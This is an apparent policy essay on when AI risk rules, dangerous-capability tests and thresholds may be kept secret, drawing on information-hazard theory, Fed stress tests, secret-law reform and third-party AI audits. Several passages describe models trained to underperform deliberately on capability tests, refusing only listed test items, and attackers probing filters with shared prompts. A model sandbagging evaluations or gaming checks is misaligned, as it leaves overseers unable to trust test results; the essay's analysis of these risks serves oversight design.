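In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public, which helps people who would not have known where to look. A virology test could create all three. Even if every answer is in a published journal, a list of 300 questions shows which problems matter most in growing a virus.

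Bostrom's typology of information hazards is broad enough to include the risk that a firm loses intellectual property to a rival, so a developer that calls a passage an information hazard has not yet given a security reason for withholding it. The typology also does not weigh the harm from publishing something against the possible benefits.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

Swire tried to do that weighing. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that cannot both be right. Programmers tell each other that there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. He suggests asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four situations:

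| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Only the military case clearly favours secrecy. In the information-sharing case, both defenders and attackers need the information, so the best answer may be to tell defenders privately.

Swire's 2001 draft lists the factors that determine how much secrecy is worth. His example is a pit covered with leaves, dug to catch trespassers:

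- **Repetition.** The pit works best against someone who has never walked the path.
- **Learning.** A trespasser who survives knows where the pit is.
- **Communication.** If trespassers talk to each other, the pit stops working against all of them.
- **Improvement.** Publishing a defence may lead people to find its flaws and fix them, which makes secrecy less attractive. If nobody can fix the flaw, publishing it only helps attackers.
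- **Accountability.** Openness can make the owner of a system answer for how it is run, including whether it obeys the law.

A defender can sometimes restore the advantage of secrecy by digging new pits at random. Hidden cameras differ from pits because a trespasser can walk past one repeatedly without learning it is there.

Hiding the general design of an AI model's filter does not protect it for long, because attackers can try thousands of prompts, see which ones get through and share them online. The filter's exact settings are worth hiding while they contain weaknesses that the developer cannot yet fix. The case for secrecy is stronger for the developer's rules for deciding which accounts look suspicious, because users who are being watched may never find out why.

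*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that disclosing software flaws in full, rather than in a more limited way, made attacks on them spread faster and reach more targets. This supports a delay before publishing a specific weakness in S, but we can't infer much from it about publishing a general rule, which need not contain any weakness to exploit.

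### Two cases: biology questions and a cyber threshold

Suppose D contains 300 questions, with answers, about growing and modifying dangerous viruses. An attacker needs to read the answers only once to benefit. An outsider cannot work out the questions by trial and error, as someone probing a filter can, because only the examiners and the developers' models see them. But one person could make the questions and answers available to everyone by leaking them.

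Publishing the questions would help defenders only a little. More readers would find more mistakes, but a few dozen vetted virologists could find most of them. Keeping the questions secret would reduce public accountability somewhat, but the examiners could restore part of it by publishing the general topics, the number of questions and the scores of human experts. This is close to Swire's military case, so the questions should stay secret.

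Now suppose that T is a score on a test of hacking ability, and that a model that scores above T counts as dangerous. According to The Next Web, the US government classifies its own version of this number. It is not obvious how an attacker could use it. The number of attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat is sensitive because a terrorist group that knew it could bring one more. A hacker who learns that T is 60 per cent gains no similar advantage, because they will use the best model available either way.

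Developers can also infer a secret threshold from officials' decisions. Suppose a developer knows only that T is between 0 and 100, and can estimate how its models would score. If officials clear a model that scores 50 and stop one that scores 75, T must be between those scores. If each verdict halves the remaining range, five verdicts narrow it to 100/2⁵, or about three points. Real developers could not choose their models' scores so precisely, and their own tests would only approximate D. But companies that put many models through the process would learn roughly where T is, while newcomers and the public would not.

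Defenders have more use for the threshold than for the biology questions. Hospitals, banks and software companies need to know when models become good enough at hacking to change the risks they face. There are too many of them to brief in secret, which is when Swire thinks publication helps most.

The best objection to publishing T is that a developer could aim to score just below it, at 59 per cent, by withholding tools that would help the model during the test or training the model to do badly. But the developer would do much the same if it had learned T privately from officials or worked it out from their verdicts. Examiners can make cheating harder by keeping the questions secret and running the test themselves.

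A bare score means little to attackers or voters who do not know what D measures. A description such as "can break into a typical company network without human help" would be more useful to voters. A foreign government might also learn more from it about which attacks worry American officials, so the case for withholding is strongest for such descriptions.

### Publishing the method and holding back the questions

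AI models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. If examiners publish a question and its answer, both can end up in a model's training data, even if nobody means to cheat. Researchers call this contamination. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out.

In 2025, Balunović and colleagues described MathArena, a benchmark that limits contamination by testing models on problems from new mathematics competitions soon after the problems are released. They compared models' results on older and newer competitions and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose problems had been online for longer.

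Examiners can keep some test questions private to check whether a model has already seen the public ones. If it scores 80 per cent on the public questions and 60 per cent on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones. Without the private set, readers would have taken 80 per cent as a measure of its ability.

A developer may want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because a higher score would bring more restrictions. A developer that has the 300 test questions could train the model to fail them while keeping the underlying skills, whereas ordinary training on the questions would raise the score. If the test measured whether the model refused dangerous requests, the developer could train it to refuse exactly the ones on the list. In either case, a reassuring score would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

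The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much examiners can publish without releasing the questions. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations introduced it in 2025, with 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. They described how experts wrote and reviewed the questions and how answers were marked, but they did not release the full set of questions. They reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent.

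A reader can learn from those figures that a 2025 model did better than most of the experts, and can criticise the method, without learning anything about growing a virus. The reader still has to trust that the official answers are right. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can also see the withheld questions, unless somebody else controls the test.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

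Bank regulators have long worried that publishing a method will invite cheating. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly tests how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It applies shocks such as rising unemployment to each bank's accounts and uses 21 component models to project the bank's capital over nine quarters.

A bank's result in the Fed's stress test helps set how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12 per cent and falls to 9 per cent at its lowest point in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent over four quarters. The Fed's formula then gives a buffer of (12 − 9) + 0.5 = 3.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The models used in the test were therefore part of a binding rule, but the Fed withheld much of their detail from the banks. It published the scenarios and the results, and from 2019 it listed the main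 variables in each model.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made the case in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) for keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret. He expected banks that knew the models to buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, or to make their accounts look safer than usual at the time of the test. If many banks favoured the same assets, the whole system would become more fragile. Banks might also neglect their own methods of measuring risk, producing what he called a "model monoculture".

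Groups representing the banks sued the Fed, claiming that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). They announced the lawsuit on 24 December 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The day before, the Fed had promised to disclose the models, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit.

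In October 2025 the Federal Reserve released the equations, variables and coefficients of its supervisory stress test models and proposed to publish updated versions every year. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argued that publication would let academics and analysts help improve the models, banks plan better, and investors judge banks' risks more accurately. The Fed would also invite comments before any material change, defined as one that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

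Barr complained that the Fed should have asked whether to publish the models before publishing them, since it could not take them back. He also predicted that banks would object to any part of a model that made them hold more capital and keep quiet about parts that underestimated their risks. Public comment can have the same bias as private consultation with AI developers, because the companies with money at stake write most of the comments, but publication at least lets other people answer them.

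The proposal would still withhold the date used in one part of the test, which measures how the trading positions certain banks hold on that date would fare in a sudden market shock. The Fed would pick the date from a window of about a year and would normally tell the banks only after the window had closed. A bank that wanted to look safe on that date would therefore have to do so throughout the window. This is close to Kerckhoffs's recommendation of a public method with one secret that changes every time.

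The Fed finalised its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed expects them to halve the yearly swings in banks' capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Barr voted against them and warned that banks would become less resilient.

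It is too early to know whether he is right. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. But Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the Fed had decided to leave the banks' capital buffers unchanged whatever the result, so banks had less reason to cheat. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saw that freeze as itself a drawback of disclosure, because banks kept outdated buffers while the Fed consulted on its models.

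The Fed's experience with bank tests suggests that fear of gaming is a weak reason to hide a whole AI test method, provided that examiners keep some part of the test unpredictable. It does not show that examiners can publish everything, because an AI developer that has trained its model to fail a test may leave much less evidence than a bank that games one, whose accounts the Fed can still examine.

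### Conditions for tolerating secret law

Dakota Rudesill, the law professor who counted Congress's classified provisions, describes three options in a 2016 policy brief. According to Rudesill, in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, Americans can end secret law, live with it or reform it. If they choose reform, he would let them keep some secret law on these conditions:

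- Public statutes, as the public understands them, override secret law.
- Secret law cannot create or expand crimes.
- The government announces each new secret law with a public notice, which he calls a "bell ringer".
- Congress can see all of it.
- It expires or becomes public after a fairly short time, such as four years, unless the government deliberately renews it.

Goitein goes further and would replace the ordinary classification standard with one that lets officials withhold a law only if disclosure were "highly likely" to lead to death, serious injury or significant economic or property damage. For most secret laws, a panel from several agencies would decide instead of the agency that wrote the law. Congress, inspectors general and, in relevant lawsuits, judges could read a withheld law, and a public index would list its date and general subject.

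She would also keep Rudesill's four-year limit but allow only two renewals, each with the panel's unanimous approval, for a maximum of 12 years. Some things could never be secret, including pure legal analysis. Still, she allows that a complete ban might work better, because officials tend to stretch any exception.

Goitein expects few rules to need secrecy, because general rules do not normally name targets, sources or dates. When a legal opinion mixes law with sensitive facts, she wants it written so that the facts can be removed later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began writing opinions this way after the 2013 leaks, which suggests that secrecy sometimes results from how officials write a document.

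### A five-part test

Combining these proposals gives five conditions for withholding part of an AI risk rule:

1. **Necessity.** Publishing it would be highly likely to cause serious harm, either by helping an attacker or by making the test so easy to cheat that dangerous models pass.
2. **Separability.** Officials withhold only the harmful part and publish everything that they can separate from it.
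3. **Notice.** The public knows that the part exists, what it is about and why officials have withheld it.
4. **Review.** Somebody who did not write the rule and does not benefit from it can read the hidden text and object.
5. **Expiry.** The secrecy ends on a fixed date unless somebody justifies it again.

Commercial secrets do not meet the first condition. A government may still protect them under other laws, but it should say that it is doing so.

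The dangerous questions in D easily meet the first two conditions, because examiners can separate them from the method. The examiners could give notice by publishing the number of questions, the general topics and the date of the last revision, and cleared virologists could review the content. Expiry is harder because the questions carry two risks that last for different lengths of time. The risk of cheating ends when examiners retire the test, which may take only a year or two as models improve. They could then publish the harmless questions, but a recipe for a virus might still be dangerous after 12 years. Goitein reports Rudesill's distinction between secret law and secret fact, and the recipe is a fact even though it is in a test, so it is reasonable to keep it secret for longer than any rule.

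T probably does not meet the first condition. An attacker gains little from knowing it, developers can partly work it out, and voters need it to judge how much risk their government accepts. Officials who disagree should have to explain to a reviewer what harm publishing T would cause. If they can publish only a description of T in words, that is still much better than publishing nothing.

Officials should publish most of the test method, including the number of attempts, the kinds of tools the model can use, and who marks the answers. They could hold back small details they can change between tests, as the Fed does with its date.

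An AI risk rule needs to be divided into public and secret parts. If a rule covers dangerous viruses, for example, the public should know that the developer must block requests for help with them and check who is asking. The exact settings of the filter that blocks these requests and the signs that mark an account as suspicious can stay secret, but an outside reviewer should confirm that they work as publicly described.

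Results need the shortest time limits on secrecy. Officials could publish the score and the decision when the developer releases the model, and withhold details of a weakness in S until the developer has fixed it. They should set a deadline for disclosing those details, or a developer could keep a failure secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

### Where reasonable people would still differ

Goitein's "highly likely" standard suits most secret laws, but it may be too strict for knowledge about biological weapons. Suppose publishing a passage has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people. That harm is not highly likely, but the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and many people would want to withhold the passage. Relaxing the standard is risky, though, because officials can imagine a small chance of catastrophe from almost anything, and outsiders can't check their estimates.

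People also disagree about how cautious to be when a decision cannot be reversed. Barr's point about the Fed's models applies more strongly to a virology question, because a government can publish a secret later but cannot retract it once it is public. This is a reason to consult trusted outsiders before disclosure, but not to wait forever, since the public cannot recover the years in which it might have corrected a bad rule.

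How much to trust officials' judgement depends partly on how often they withhold more than they need to. Members of the public can ask US agencies to review whether a document should still be classified. Goitein found that the agencies released some or all of the information in roughly 90 per cent of cases. When requesters appealed against a refusal, a panel of senior officials from several agencies sided with them about 75 per cent of the time.

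These figures do not show that officials wrongly classify 90 per cent of their secrets, because people presumably request documents they expect to get, some of the documents had become less sensitive with age, and releasing one paragraph counts as a success. The appeals are stronger evidence, because the officials on the panel handle secrets themselves and still often disagreed with the agency that wanted to keep a document secret. One general explanation, from Swire's 2001 draft, is that government agencies have strong incentives to hide more than they should because they face no competition.

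People persuaded by this evidence will want a panel from several agencies to approve any secrecy in an AI rule from the start. Others will worry that a panel would be too slow when new models appear every few weeks. Officials could address both concerns by letting an agency withhold a passage immediately, then publishing it after, say, 60 days unless the panel agrees to keep it secret.

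## How auditors, inspectors and courts check compliance with unseen rules

When part of a rule is secret, the public cannot check whether an institution followed it, so someone with access has to check and report the result. Judges, security-cleared lawyers, inspectors, legislators, employees and auditors all do this. How much the public learns depends on what these checkers can read, what they may repeat, and whether the institution they are checking can remove them.

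### Judges who read documents in private

A US judge can read a disputed document without showing it to the party that wants it, a practice known as *in camera* review. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not let judges do this with classified records. Congress amended the Act the following year to allow it, overriding President Gerald Ford's veto.

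The judge reads the document, often with a confidential explanation from the government, but the public can read only the judgment, sometimes with passages removed. Even a short description in a judgment can be useful. The *Gilmore* judges never published the airport identification rule, but they disclosed that it let passengers choose a closer search instead of showing identification.

Judges have no stake in the rule, but they usually hear only one side's account of the secret text. If an agency tells a judge that publishing a threshold would help attackers, nobody present can object that developers could work it out from officials' verdicts. Judges can appoint a technical expert, though they seldom do. They can also decline to read the evidence, as the majority did in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. In a FOIA case, the judge decides only whether the government may withhold a rule, not whether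 anyone has followed it.

### Lawyers with security clearances

A lawyer with a security clearance can argue against the government without making its secrets public, but only if a court lets the lawyer read them. *The Dangers of Secret Law* (Schneier, 2017) quotes an account of a 2014 case in which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused to allow this. A communications company was challenging an order under Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The Justice Department relied on two earlier rulings, from 2008 and 2014, that were not public at the time.

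The company asked to read the rulings, arguing that it could not otherwise answer the government's case. It saw no security risk because its lawyers had Top Secret clearances. The court refused, saying that its own rules and Section 702 prohibited disclosure and that the constitutional right to due process did not entitle the company to see the rulings. The company therefore had to argue about precedents that only the government and the judge had read.

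Criminal defendants have faced the same obstacle. In January 2014 a federal trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show its surveillance application to Adel Daoud's security-cleared lawyers. Daoud was accused of trying to bomb a bar. An appeals court reversed the order that June. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the result but pointed out that a defendant can hardly show an application contains false statements without seeing it.

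Since 2015 the surveillance court has normally had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018 these advisers argued against the FBI's procedures for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, and the court found the procedures partly unlawful. An appeals court upheld the central finding in 2019, and the FBI had to start keeping better records of such searches. The public learned of the dispute only in October 2019, when the government released redacted rulings. The advisers have no client, however. The court decides which material is relevant for them to see, and they cannot appeal on their own if they lose.

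In Britain, special advocates represent people in cases that involve secret evidence. Once they have read the evidence, they generally need permission to speak to the person they represent. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A similar minimum would help an AI developer whose model had failed a classified test. Officials could tell the developer which ability worried them without revealing the test questions, and the developer's engineers could then help its lawyer decide whether the test had gone wrong.

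### Inspectors general and congressional committees

An inspector general works inside a government agency, investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Unlike judges, inspectors general can look at the records behind a decision without waiting for a lawsuit.

In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general showed how much access to supporting files can matter when checking compliance. FBI rules required agents to keep a file supporting every factual claim in an application for a surveillance order. The inspector general selected 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported claims. Surveillance court judges had read such applications in private for years, but they had not seen the files. The Justice Department later told the court that nearly all of the errors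 were immaterial, so the findings are better evidence that agents broke the filing rule than that they misled judges about anything important.

The public usually gets an inspector general's report with classified passages removed. The main weakness is that a President can dismiss an inspector general. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

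The NSA's inspector general would be well placed to check whether officials apply the threshold in Executive Order 14409 consistently. Unlike any single developer, the inspector general could compare the scores of several models with the decisions made about those models.

Congressional committees have more power than inspectors general because Congress can change the law or cut off funding. But members who learn a secret often cannot use it in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." As a member of the intelligence committee, Wyden knew about the bulk collection of telephone records, but he did not correct the answer in public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but a member who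 reveals classified information there can still lose a committee seat.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal breaches that outsiders would not think to look for. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

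SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found that a test had been skipped would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect reports to journalists. From 2027 the Attorney General is due to publish anonymous, combined information about employees' reports, so the public may learn that employees have complained but not which company they work for.

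Illinois has adopted similar protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish the Illinois law from California's and New York's.

Secrecy inside a company makes whistleblowing less likely to work. An engineer who sees a model score 63 per cent on a test cannot report a breach if only the legal department knows that the limit is 60. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, write that employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or doubt that anything will change. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, so that employees do not have to decide on their own to make a formal complaint.

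### The audits that Illinois will require

Third-party audits are a more regular check than leaks or lawsuits. Illinois was the first state to require them for frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, but the audits do not start until 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complied with the Act's main duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

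The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls". The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

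The auditor sees more than the state does, because the Act gives officials access only to the redacted report. The developer's duties under audit include following the redaction rules, so the audit should cover whether its earlier redactions were necessary. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, and no independent person has to review those redactions until the next year's audit.

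An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, capped the penalty at $1 million for a first failure to have an audit and $3 million for each later one. The embarrassment of a bad report may deter a company with revenues above $500 million more than these fines would.

The federal government has obtained a looser promise. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December.

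### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
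|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sustained deception | $1 million or more |
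| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and major decisions as they happen | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Under the example rule, an AAL-1 auditor could run test D and compare the score with threshold T, but would largely take the developer's word that the tested model was the one it released. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the two models matched, repeat some of the developer's own tests and ask staff how they made the decision. At AAL-3, the auditor would also look for other models the developer never mentioned.

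Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that even with early investment, AAL-3 might not be ready until early 2027 and AAL-4 might not be ready until late 2027.

Some argue that an audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead readers about the rest. A safeguard might protect the public chatbot but be missing from a version built for one large customer, or the developer might loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. An audit conclusion should therefore name the model and settings it covers and expire when they change significantly.

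A yearly audit is a poor fit for companies that release new models every few months. Automated monitoring can help between audits, but it gives the auditor lasting access to sensitive systems. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict what auditors can copy, but those restrictions make it harder for others to repeat the auditors' work.

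### Turning a framework into something an auditor can check

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. Auditors can check only compliance with a public rule and leave its adequacy to public debate. If the rule is secret, outsiders can't debate it, so an auditor who checks only compliance may certify that a company obeys a limit too lax to be useful.

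Vague promises are a further problem because almost any conduct satisfies them. One remedy is to turn each promise into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. The paper gives the example of a company that promises to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. The company could appoint two people to monitor the safety case, review the threats to the model every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random sample of these controls.

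Controls make compliance easier to measure, but a company can complete every step without making its model safer. For example, it can hold a required quarterly meeting where nobody raises the problem that matters. Reviewers therefore need other evidence, such as system logs and interviews with the people who run the tests.

It is hard to find one firm that can do all of this. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high for compliance reviews and handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR high for knowledge of AI, low for compliance reviews and in the middle for handling secrets. They suggest combining the two. The evaluators could sensibly run test D while the accountants check who approved the release and when.

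### How many decisions an auditor needs to check

An auditor often cannot examine every decision a company makes. Suppose that a share p of the decisions breaks the rule and the auditor checks n of them at random. One check finds no breach with probability 1 − p, so n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of decisions break the rule, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one breach. Checking 59 raises the chance to about 95 per cent.

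| Share of decisions that break the rule | Chance that 20 checks find a breach | Chance that 59 checks find a breach | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list of decisions. If the developer leaves the worst ones off the list, sampling will not find them. The auditor must also choose the sample, since a developer that picks its own 59 decisions will pick good ones. The Justice Department's inspector general selected the 29 surveillance applications by judgement, so the results exposed a serious problem but could not give a reliable error rate for all applications.

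Auditors must also recognise a breach when they see one. If they notice only half of the breaches they examine, p in the formula falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one breach in 20 checks falls from 64 to about 40 per cent. This is likely to matter for AI, where a reviewer may have to judge whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test.

The formula treats the checks as independent, which is accurate enough when the list is long. When the list is short, checking a different decision each time gives a higher chance of finding a violation than the formula does. If 2 of 40 decisions break the rule, checking 20 different decisions finds at least one violation with probability 1 − (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), or about 76 per cent.

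A developer may release only a handful of frontier models in a year, so an auditor should check every release decision. Sampling makes more sense for decisions a company makes thousands of times, such as whether to let a suspicious customer keep an account. But random sampling is bad at finding a single disastrous violation. If one of 1,000 decisions broke the rule, a random sample of 59 would have only a 5.9 per cent chance of including it. Auditors should therefore also target the most dangerous decisions, such as those in which a manager overruled the safety team.

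If 5 per cent or more of a developer's decisions broke the rule, an auditor would be unlikely to check 59 of them without finding a breach. But a clean result does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the developer complies.

### Outside reviews so far

Existing reviews of AI developers give outside experts some access to confidential evidence, but the companies keep considerable control. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. It had similar access for its 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report.

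Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* describes a review of OpenAI in which two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than 1,000 logs of what its AI agents had done.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented. They said the report left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified, and they praised the access they were given. The report is a much better account than OpenAI could have given of itself. Still, changes in emphasis and tone matter to readers who cannot see the logs, and those readers would need the first draft to judge how much these changes mattered.

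The same article summarises a Reuters investigation from October 2026, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought strict editorial control over future evaluators' reports. Anthropic said its existing evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose substantial changes.

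Developers need some way to keep trade secrets and dangerous details out of a public report. But a right to approve the whole text would also let a company block criticism that contains no secrets. A neutral arbitrator could decide disputed cuts, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and the auditor could publish how many cuts the company requested.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators may fear losing access to a company's future models, which could influence even a non-profit that charges nothing.

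Fear of losing their reputation can push auditors to be strict. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But Andersen's clients and investors could eventually see that Enron had failed. If a secret AI rule is too lax, or a developer breaks it without causing an accident, nobody may ever discover that the audit was poor.

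An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can reduce false reporting. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. A judgement about an AI model is also harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney smoke.

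For AI, insurers or customers could pay the auditors, or a regulator could pay them from a levy on developers. Insurers would have reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they may care less about disasters that their policies exclude for being too large. A levy fits secret rules better, because the regulator could also assign the auditors and compare their work.

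The small number of experts makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and make everyone else involved in the audit disclose theirs. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron collapsed.

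The Transparency Coalition reports that one new California law creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, while another starts a process for setting standards. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. OpenAI has endorsed a federal measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of these steps by itself stops a developer from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

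### What a statement of compliance should contain

"The developer complies with its safety rules" tells readers almost nothing if they cannot read the rules. Brundage and colleagues would have an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For a hidden rule, the public version should also give readers as much as possible of what they would have looked for in the text:

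- the date and version of the rule, and whether it changed during the audit;
- a plain description of the duty, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair;
- the models, decisions and dates that the audit covered;
- what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused to show;
- how many decisions the auditor checked, how the auditor chose them and how many broke the rule;
- whether the auditor judged the rule to be strict enough or only checked compliance with it;
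- who chose and paid the auditor, and what the company cut or changed in the report.

For the example rule, an auditor might write that a developer released four models between January and June, and that the audit covered all four under the 3 January version of the rule. The auditor ran test D on each model. Three scored below T, and the fourth scored above it but had safeguards S in place on the day of its release. Two virologists reviewed T for the auditor and considered it strict enough. The developer refused a request to interview one former employee.

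That statement doesn't reveal T or any test questions, but readers can still challenge it. Journalists could ask about a fifth model that the company seems to have released in May, and the former employee might contact the auditor. A company's refusal to provide evidence should also affect the auditor's conclusion. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason.

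Many companies may prefer to disclose less about their reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from keeping a review completely secret to publishing a detailed report with follow-up actions. The international association of nuclear operators reviews plants, and operators keep the results confidential, although a plant can announce that a review took place. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, which makes the reviews useful to the plant, but a confidential review gives people who live nearby little reason to feel safer.

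### What outsiders can check when they can read the text

Studies of public commitments show how much people can find out without special access. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided them into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the commitments to limit interpretation. A company scored a point if public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

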